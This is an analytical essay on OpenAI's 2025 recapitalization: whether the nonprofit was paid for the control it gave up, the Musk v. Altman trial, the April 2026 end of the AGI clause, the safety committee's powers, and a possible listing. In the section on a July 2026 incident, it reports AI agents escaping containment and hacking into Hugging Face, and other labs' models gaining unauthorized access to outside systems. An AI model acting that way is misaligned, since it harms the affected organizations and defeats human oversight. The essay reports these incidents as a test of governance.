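There is a good argument that the 26 percent stake did not need to include a control premium. A buyer pays that premium to run a company, and nobody bought that power here. Microsoft owns more of the stock than the nonprofit does but can't appoint any directors. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that "the non-profit still controls the for-profit", according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

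The MOU partly supports her. It promises that the nonprofit will "retain control and oversight", and it requires the SSC's approval right to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". But it ties only the safety powers to earlier practice, not the nonprofit's power to give the company orders, which disappeared along with the general partner. Not For Private Gain called the result "a significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's earlier management-level control.

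Value can also move without a sale. Suppose a founder who can block any dividend agrees to a new charter that limits this right to dividends above $1 billion. The other shareholders can now receive dividends that the founder would have blocked, and they would probably have paid for the change. OpenAI's stockholders gained something similar, because the company's directors must now weigh stockholders' interests in every decision outside safety and security.

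Altman's argument therefore works for the powers the nonprofit kept, such as appointing directors and halting a release, but it doesn't explain why the nonprofit should have received nothing for the powers it lost.

### If some control went unpaid for

OpenAI's legal position is the best evidence that nobody paid for the powers the nonprofit lost. Its lawyers told Bonta in May 2025 that control would not change and that no valuation based on a change of control was required. If OpenAI's advisers worked on that basis, they assigned zero value to whatever powers the nonprofit lost.

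The later documents fit this reading. The MOU has 28 numbered paragraphs, many of them about the nonprofit's rights, but none provides compensation for a right the nonprofit lost. Delaware's announcement lists eight commitments, none concerning payment. Someone could still have put a price on control in a confidential appraisal that the public documents don't mention.

The amount at stake may have been modest by OpenAI's standards. In market evidence from takeovers of blocks of shares, control is worth about 2 to 14 percent of a company's value, or $10 billion to $70 billion for a company worth $500 billion. If the nonprofit lost a third of its control (a guess), the missing payment would be about $3 billion to $23 billion. This estimate would include the lost powers' value to investors but not their value to the mission.

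Mowshowitz calls the whole deal a theft, but he was "reasonably happy" with its terms on control. He thought the previous arrangement could not have lasted, given what had already happened, and that the new safety powers, if they endured, would matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits. On that view the lost powers were worth little, because the nonprofit could hardly use them. He regretted that the nonprofit had no direct power to hire or fire the chief executive, and he warned that a nonprofit that gives up financial rights tends to give up control rights later.

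The argument that the nonprofit went unpaid looks stronger for the carve-out than for control, because the nonprofit lost its separate right to govern AGI and shared in Microsoft's concessions only as a stockholder. How much it lost depends on what Microsoft can now do with AGI. Altman testified in May 2026 that Microsoft can commercialize AGI only to the extent that OpenAI does so itself or with other partners. He said Microsoft would not get a system that OpenAI held back for safety reasons.

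If Altman's description is right, the nonprofit can still keep a dangerous system off the market through the SSC, but it lost the ability to let some customers have AGI while shutting Microsoft out. That ability was worth a lot of money to the company, but it mattered less to safety than the power to withhold AGI from everyone. Altman was speaking after the companies amended their contract again in April 2026, so his description may not exactly match the October 2025 terms.

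### If the stock paid for everything

The nonprofit may not have needed a separate price for control, since people who negotiate a large deal usually care about the total. Its equity rose from about 2 percent to 26 percent. It also exchanged a claim that would pay out only after extreme success for stock that is valuable in more ordinary circumstances. A charity could reasonably prefer the stock even if its expected value was somewhat lower, because it can sell shares and spend the money now.

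The total was fair only if the above-cap claim, the lost control and the carve-out were together worth no more than the $120 billion of stock plus the value of the warrant and the free services. If the claim was worth $90 billion, $30 billion of stock was left to pay for the rest, which is more than the guess above for the lost control plus $5 billion for the carve-out. If Mowshowitz is right about the claim, the stock was worth at least $250 billion less than the claim alone.

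The published terms give this reading little support. The Delaware Department of Justice listed the nonprofit's control and its fair financial treatment as separate aims of Jennings's review, which suggests that the stock was not meant to make up for lost control. It's also hard for OpenAI to combine this reading with Altman's, because if control was never sold, the stock can't have been payment for it. OpenAI could argue more cautiously that the nonprofit kept its control and that, if it did lose some, the stock was generous enough to make up for the loss.

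Accepting a low total might be justified if the nonprofit had no choice. Investors from the October 2024 round could demand their money back, with 9 percent interest, if the company failed to restructure within two years. Mowshowitz thought this threat was empty. Ignoring dilution, $1 billion invested at a valuation of $157 billion was worth about $3.2 billion at a valuation of $500 billion, so an investor who took a refund of less than $1.2 billion would have given up about $2 billion. SoftBank's threat was more credible because it had not yet invested all of its money. That may have justified giving new investors ordinary stock but, as Mowshowitz argued, it doesn't explain why earlier investors, including Microsoft, should also have had their caps removed.

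### What the attorneys general relied on

According to the MOU, California Attorney General Bonta based his decision on OpenAI's representation that the recapitalization was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The "or" makes this slightly weaker than "fair and reasonable." His office was "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had provided and knew of no facts that contradicted it.

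Renny Hwang, deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of the for-profit businesses under the nonprofit, signed the MOU on the nonprofit's behalf and vouched that the deal was fair to it. That was within the rules, and the MOU also required the approval of the nonprofit's own board. But all except one of that board's members would also sit on the new company's board.

OpenAI gave formal notice of the deal on 10 and 13 October 2025, about two weeks before Bonta's office signed. But the office had been asking OpenAI questions since at least December 2024, so it had much longer than two weeks to study the plan. Bonta also promised not to object only on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material fact. That condition would fail if OpenAI had withheld an appraisal showing a much higher value for what the nonprofit gave up.

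Delaware's review was more independent. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis "to fully analyze the proposed transaction". She wanted the nonprofit to be treated fairly both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology, which suggests that her office regarded the free services as part of the exchange. But her announcement gives no figure for any part of the exchange and does not mention what Moelis concluded.

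Even a favourable opinion from Moelis might not have included a price for control, because advisers who assess fairness generally ask whether the total falls within a reasonable range. If Moelis had valued what the nonprofit was giving up at between $90 billion and $140 billion, a $130 billion stake would have counted as fair, whether control accounted for $1 billion of that or $40 billion.

Neither attorney general's published terms include a value for control, and Not For Private Gain's detailed review of the deal cites no valuation of it either. More may come out if OpenAI goes public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company submitted a draft prospectus to US regulators in June 2026, but the draft was confidential and the company had not decided when to go ahead.

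### The experts in *Musk v. Altman*

The spring 2026 trial did not produce a valuation, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the regulators' conclusions from the jury. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that they had negotiated with the attorneys general, but not what the attorneys general decided. The judge excluded the MOU and Delaware's letter partly because nobody from either attorney general's office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have cross-examined anyone about them.

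She did allow a valuation by C. Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert. Wazzan estimated that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions, based on Musk's share of the early donations, the stake proposed for him in 2017, his stake in his own AI company, xAI, and his non-financial help. The estimate divides up credit for creating OpenAI's value, but doesn't address what the nonprofit gave up in 2025 or what the exchange should have cost.

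None of the law professors who testified about fairness was brought in to value anything. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), Musk retained Schizer to discuss the customs and governance of nonprofits. OpenAI called Daniel Hemel of New York University to explain how nonprofits deal with for-profit affiliates, and Coates to rebut Schizer on governance and deal structure.

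Schizer testified that in both Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the recapitalization, the nonprofit gave up significant value to others without adequately evaluating what it got in return, Piedmont Exedra reported. He questioned whether either deal was fair to the nonprofit. All of his testimony assumed Musk's version of the facts.

Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, challenged Schizer's expertise, arguing that he knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about AI to evaluate a nonprofit board's responsibilities. Jackson also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether it lacked the money to pursue any part of its mission. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more money if the board had done its job.

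Coates thought Schizer was repeatedly wrong, partly because some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis. Local News Matters reported that Coates said he could not understand how Schizer had reached one of his conclusions.

Coates's complaint about missing analysis is a fair criticism of any claim that the nonprofit received too little, because that claim requires an estimate of what the nonprofit gave up. It is a weaker reply to the claim that the board failed to evaluate what it was giving up. A board can skip an evaluation and still end up with a fair price, as the Kirby foundation's board did with its listed shares. OpenAI's directors had no market price for control or for the carve-out, so an evaluation mattered more. Accounts of Coates's testimony do not mention a valuation of his own.

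He did offer the jury a broader measure of success, saying that OpenAI "took $60 million" and "grew it into $200 billion". When Musk's lawyer suggested during cross-examination that OpenAI could have raised charitable donations instead of dealing with Microsoft, Altman similarly replied that he knew of no way he could have gotten much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit.

Those figures are good evidence that creating the company in 2019 made the nonprofit rich, but not that it got a fair price in 2025. If the nonprofit had been entitled to $300 billion and received $200 billion, it would have lost $100 billion, and its growth from $60 million would still look impressive. Part of the $200 billion also comes from the rise in the company's value after the exchange, which benefited every stockholder.

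Hemel looked at the 100 largest charities in the United States and found that 92 percent had for-profit subsidiaries. He said it was not unusual for the subsidiary to be bigger than its parent, and gave the $30 billion Hershey Company as an example. In most of the cases he examined, the nonprofit had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has over the company.

That undercuts any suggestion that OpenAI's structure is improper merely because a charity owns a huge business. But Hemel compared the control OpenAI's nonprofit has now with what other charities have, and a price for control depends on how much the nonprofit had before. A homeowner who sells half of a large garden should be paid for it, even if the remaining half is bigger than the neighbours' gardens. The comparison also treats all subsidiaries alike. The Hershey school needs only money from its company, while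 OpenAI's nonprofit exists to influence the technology its subsidiary builds.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to reach a unanimous verdict for OpenAI. They found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing on both of his claims, which were that the defendants had breached a charitable trust and had unjustly enriched themselves. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the deadline as three years. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed both claims.

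The jury did not decide any question about value. Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the questions about whether anyone had breached a trust if they found that the claims came too late. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that they answered only the questions about timing. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that they also never reached the question of whether Microsoft had helped with a breach.

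The judge alone would have decided on remedies in a second phase, which was due to start on the day of the verdict. Musk had asked for up to $134 billion. That figure came from the defendants' alleged gains, not from the price of anything the nonprofit had sold, so its closeness to the value of the nonprofit's stake in October 2025 means little.

Musk announced that he would appeal, but he first needed a separate final judgment on the two claims because his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language commentary published after 10 August 2026, reported that the judge had not granted that judgment, that Musk had filed no notice of appeal and that a court-appointed mediator was trying to settle the whole case. An appeal would also begin with whether he sued in time, which is a separate question from what control was worth.

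Bonta and Jennings were not parties to the case, so the verdict does not limit what they can do. They are also the outsiders most likely to know whether anyone priced control, because OpenAI gave Bonta's office its documents and Moelis worked for Jennings.

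## 2026: the AGI clause ends and the remaining control is tested

On 27 April 2026, three weeks before the verdict in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms that removed most of what was left of the AGI clause. Willison quotes a joint statement from 27 February in which they had said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same.

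### The April 2026 terms

Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with total payments capped. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have made payments to Microsoft until the expert panel verified AGI. The amendment set a fixed end date instead. Suppose OpenAI has revenue of $100 billion a year and pays Microsoft 20 percent of it. If the panel would have verified AGI at the start of 2028, the new terms cost OpenAI three extra years of payments, or $60 billion. If the panel would not have verified it until the start of 2034, the new terms save OpenAI the same amount. A low cap would make the deal better for OpenAI in both cases.

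OpenAI therefore gains from the change if AGI comes late, and Microsoft gains if it comes early. This is odd because OpenAI's leaders have generally expected AGI sooner than Microsoft's. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system he would call AGI. OpenAI may have doubted that a panel would agree with him quickly, or the cap may be low enough to make up for the lost savings. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have struggled to value a company that owed a fifth of its revenue until an unpredictable date.

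OpenAI also gained the freedom to license the same technology to Microsoft's rivals. That gives the company a little more say over who uses AGI, but through 2032 it still can't shut Microsoft out.

The panel has very little left to decide, because Microsoft's exclusivity has ended and the payments no longer depend on AGI. The April terms on models and products don't mention research methods, so Microsoft might still lose access to research methods if the panel verified AGI before the end of 2030. Willison concludes that the clause is dead, and notes that The Verge thought so too. Even if the research term survives, it would not help the nonprofit keep an AGI system away from Microsoft's customers.

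### Whether the nonprofit had a say

The nonprofit probably didn't have to approve the April amendment, because none of the six vetoes or four notice requirements in the MOU (California Attorney General, 2025) mentions a licence or a commercial contract.

The closest is the nonprofit's veto over a sale of material assets or a "Deemed Liquidation Event". Investors' contracts often define such an event to include an exclusive licence of nearly all of a company's technology, because a company that has granted one may have little left to sell. But the April amendment ended an exclusive licence instead of granting one, so it is hard to see how the veto would apply.

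The April terms gave Microsoft no new models. One could still argue that the change was a safety matter, since the SSC oversees how OpenAI deploys its models and the contract affects who can deploy them, but this argument would have been much stronger in October 2025, when Microsoft gained the right to use models built after AGI.

California's attorney general may have heard about the plan in advance at his office's regular meetings with the company's managers, but the MOU gives him no power to stop a contract he hears about this way. His decision not to object to the recapitalization also depended on there being no material change in OpenAI's business that would have required it to update its information. That condition most naturally covers changes before the recapitalization closed, not a contract OpenAI signed six months later.

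The nonprofit's directors almost certainly knew about the amendment, because all but one of them also sat on the company's board. But as nonprofit directors they had no vote on the contract. They could object only by threatening to replace the company's directors, and they held most of those seats themselves.

### The committee's two requests for delay

The SSC has a more direct power and has used it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed models. He said nobody had pushed back.

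This is the best public evidence that the nonprofit's remaining control has some effect, and Kolter gave it under oath. But as far as Not For Private Gain's account of his testimony shows, he did not tell the court which models the committee had delayed, for how long or why. The committee existed before the recapitalization, so it may have made one or both requests before then.

The company may not have resisted because it accepts the committee's authority, or because the committee has only asked for things the company didn't mind giving. If a new model would bring in $200 million a week, a two-week delay would cost $400 million in early sales, some of which the company may recover later. Cancelling a model that cost $5 billion to develop would be a much harder test. The board's power to dismiss Altman also looked secure before the board tried to use it in 2023.

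### Staff and information

The committee consists of part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. Those hires and later recruits mostly work on grants and general operations. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme on resilience to AI, and Jacob Trefethen runs the life sciences programme. The nonprofit still had no chief executive in September.

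Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the nonprofit had no staff for AI safety research. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The nonprofit doesn't need to do safety research to oversee people who do, but the SSC needs somebody to check what those people tell it, and Taylor's description leaves out that job.

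The company may already be lending staff to the nonprofit under their services agreement, which is not public. But borrowed staff would be in an awkward position, since they would later return to working for the managers whose decisions they had examined. There may also be fewer specialists to borrow. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the MOU, lists four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, though some of their members may have moved to other teams.

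OpenAI's written procedures may also make the committee easier to overlook. The company uses its April 2025 Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain reported that, as of September 2026, the framework did not reflect the committee's power to stop a release. An employee who followed it carefully could fail to notice that a decision should go to the committee.

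### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped containment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Not For Private Gain called this the most significant test yet of the new arrangements because it involved decisions about testing and supervising models. The company's directors may consider only the mission when making such decisions.

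OpenAI has not said publicly whether the SSC knew about earlier problems or took part in the decisions that led to the incident. If managers told neither the committee nor the company's directors, Kolter's right to see what the directors see would not have helped. More staff and stricter reporting rules might fix that. If the committee knew and let the work continue, those measures would help less, and the question would be whether its members had judged the danger reasonably.

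Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of this incident. The rating is suitably cautious, since a serious security failure doesn't prove that directors put profit first. Not For Private Gain also notes that models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Proof would require a record of what the directors considered, and OpenAI has not published one.

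OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation. In August the company announced new safeguards, promised to update the Preparedness Framework and took steps to slow model training. In September it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to an essay described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI wrote that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

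OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organizations that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI also urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

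These are substantial steps, but the company announced them as its own, and the public accounts don't credit the committee with the September pause. If managers chose to pause, that is evidence that they will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but not that the nonprofit could have made them do it. Managers could also end a pause that they had started voluntarily.

OpenAI's essay, published at the end of November under the names of Altman, Brockman and the company, also proposes a new way to decide how far AI should go. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and all leading laboratories would follow shared standards. In 2019 OpenAI had planned for the nonprofit's board to govern AGI. Shared standards could cover rivals that the nonprofit has no power over, but only if those rivals agreed to them. This partly answers McLean's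 objection that control of one company no longer matters much.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), a law professor's comparison of the leading AI companies, argues that their different structures make little difference in the end because all of them resolve tensions "in favor of financial interest". The end of the AGI clause fits that view well. A costly pause in training is harder to explain that way, although OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. Another incident could have driven customers away, and California's attorney general was already investigating the first. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents about OpenAI's safety incidents.

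### The compliance record

Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with each of its promises to the attorneys general. The table shows the ratings, as of September 2026, for the promises most relevant to control.

| Promise | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N stock |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The July incident and others |
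| The SSC can require safety measures or halt a release | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
| The company supplies staff and resources for free | Potentially noncompliant | No known oversight staff and no chief executive |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Many directors have business ties to OpenAI |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | The deadline was in late October |
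| The company publishes a yearly report on its mission | To be determined | No report had appeared |
| The nonprofit gives notice before major changes to its control | Presumed compliant | No known change had required notice |

The rating on independence depends on the definition used. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI meets the requirement on a narrow definition. But under the MOU an independent director must also have no interest that could compromise their judgement, and the company's board decides whether a director meets that test. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough OpenAI customers to feature on its website. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI, and that D'Angelo owns equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about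 two months after the MOU.

None of this shows that a director acted improperly. The ties matter because a director whose business buys from or sells to OpenAI could lose money if the SSC stopped a major release.

### The second independent director

OpenAI filled the second nonprofit-only seat on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined only the nonprofit's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join both.

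The appointment may not match the exact wording of the MOU, under which "at least one current [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter was to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, one of the directors at that time should have left the company's board. In November 2026, a page on OpenAI's website still described the change this way and also listed Christiano as a director. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise harsh, accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

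The choice affects how much the boards overlap. If one of the original directors had left the company's board and OpenAI had added nobody, six of the nonprofit's eight directors, or 75 percent, would have sat on both boards. After the appointments of Vélez, Vince and Christiano, nine of eleven do, or 82 percent. A majority of the nonprofit's board is now six, so Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four directors who sit on both boards.

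Christiano's appointment probably matters more to the SSC, which he also joined, because the committee can halt a release on its own authority. He is its second member who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and he knows from experience how OpenAI trains its models. He has also evaluated advanced models for the US government, where he remained an adviser but agreed to stay out of matters involving OpenAI. His expertise makes the committee less dependent on managers' explanations, though it doesn't provide full-time staff.

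### The missing annual report

The company must also publish a report at least once a year demonstrating progress towards its mission. There was still no sign of the first one in early December 2026, more than a month after the anniversary of the recapitalization. The MOU sets no exact date, so OpenAI might argue that it could publish the report at any time in 2026, but the more natural reading is that the report was due by the end of October.

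The delay leaves several questions about control unanswered. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what counts as a "safety and security" decision, which OpenAI could do by publishing the wording of its contract with the nonprofit. It also asked when the SSC had used its powers, how OpenAI had informed the SSC of security incidents, and whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It asked OpenAI to confirm, too, that the nonprofit's powers would survive a stock-market listing.

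### Class N stock after a listing

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, after it raised $122 billion (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO, the latest in a stream of possible*). The company filed its draft prospectus in June, and in November its president, Brockman, said it expected to be ready for a listing in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

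EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by December OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027. In the meantime it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

There is no public information on what will happen to the Class N stock. The prospectus should explain this, because the filing has to describe stockholders' rights. US rules require a company to make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

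The nonprofit can appoint directors for as long as it holds the Class N stock, so a listing would not by itself end that power. The company could probably sell ordinary shares to the public without the nonprofit's approval, because the relevant veto covers stock that can vote for directors. If investors insisted on electing some of the directors, the company would need the nonprofit's approval, and the nonprofit would first have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice.

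The SSC's approval right should also survive, because it comes from a contract between the company and the nonprofit and does not depend on who owns the shares. The two sides could amend that contract, but they would have to promptly send any material amendment to California's attorney general.

Investors may press for such changes. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an article about Anthropic's planned listing, shareholders generally dislike public benefit corporations because the form gives the board more power. Few of these corporations are publicly traded, and the article's examples, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller than OpenAI.

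New shares would also reduce the nonprofit's ability to protect directors from removal. If the $852 billion valuation included the $122 billion of new money, the March investors received about 14 percent of the company, and the nonprofit's 26 percent stake fell to about 22 percent. If removing a director takes two-thirds of all shares, doing so against the nonprofit's wishes would now take about 86 percent of the other shares, down from 90 percent.

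A listing might make such a removal harder in practice, even though it would further dilute the nonprofit's stake. Many small shareholders never vote, and under a rule that counts all shares, not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the director. A few large private investors can also coordinate much more easily than millions of small ones.

### What a share price would and would not reveal

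The value of the nonprofit's holdings is currently estimated, not set by a market price, according to Claims Journal (2026). The nonprofit's tax filing put them at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report. About $140.2 billion of this was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares.

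The second figure is presumably the value of the warrant. If so, the nonprofit received noticeably more in the recapitalization than the $130 billion in stock. Not For Private Gain had criticized OpenAI for not fully disclosing the warrant's terms.

The filing doesn't seem to list a separate value for the nonprofit's votes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the equity and the share rights account for the whole total. The equity figure could include a small amount for control, since it was $10.2 billion higher than the stake's value in October, but the company may simply have become more valuable in those two months. A tax return also isn't meant to estimate what someone would pay for the power to appoint a board, so the missing entry doesn't mean that anyone judged the votes worthless.

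Critics want an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the listing. In May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to commission such a valuation and make sure that the nonprofit received what it was owed, the Economic Security Project reported.

A listing would leave much less room for argument about the value of the nonprofit's equity. At a market value of $1.25 trillion, a 22 percent stake would be worth $275 billion. The nonprofit might not be able to sell all of it at that price, since a very large sale would push the price down.

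The same price would not reveal the value of the Class N stock. There would be no price gap between share classes to measure, because only the ordinary shares would trade, and they can't elect directors. Their price would tell us what investors would pay for OpenAI while the nonprofit controls it:

market value = value without nonprofit control − discount for nonprofit control

Only the left-hand side, the market value, would be visible. A market value of $1.25 trillion could mean that OpenAI would be worth the same without the nonprofit, or that it would be worth $1.35 trillion and investors were deducting $100 billion for the nonprofit's control. If investors thought the nonprofit's control made OpenAI more valuable, for example by reducing the risk of a disaster, the discount would be negative.

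Comparing OpenAI with another listed AI company would not help much. Anthropic is the closest match, but it has a different business, and an independent trust can appoint most of its directors. Any gap between the two companies' valuations would have many possible causes.

Share prices would be more informative when news about control came out, as they were in the Hershey case. If the nonprofit announced that it would give up the Class N stock, and OpenAI's shares rose 4 percent more than wider market movements could explain, the gain would be $50 billion on a value of $1.25 trillion. The other stockholders would receive 78 percent of that gain, or $39 billion, which is the most they should be willing to pay the nonprofit for its votes.

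The market's reaction to an SSC decision would be harder to interpret. If the committee halted a release and the shares fell by 5 percent, part of the fall would reflect lost sales from that model. Another part would reflect the news that the model was dangerous, which would have hurt the company anyway once customers found out. Only the rest would reflect investors' fear that the committee would intervene again.

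The size of the discount also depends on whether investors think the nonprofit will use its powers. If they see a 5 percent chance that it will block something worth $200 billion to the company, they should deduct $10 billion. If they think its directors would never do so, they should deduct nothing. A discount close to zero could therefore simply mean that investors expected the nonprofit not to use its powers. Even a large discount would not include any harm to people other than investors that the nonprofit's control prevents.

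A listing could also make those powers harder to use. With a stake of $275 billion, the nonprofit would lose almost $14 billion on paper if the share price fell 5 percent, more than 300 times the $41 million it gave away in grants in 2025. The SSC's members are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide whether to halt a release. But the nonprofit is now one of the largest stockholders and needs the money for its charitable work, so they would have to ignore a loss to their own organization that the public could see the same day.
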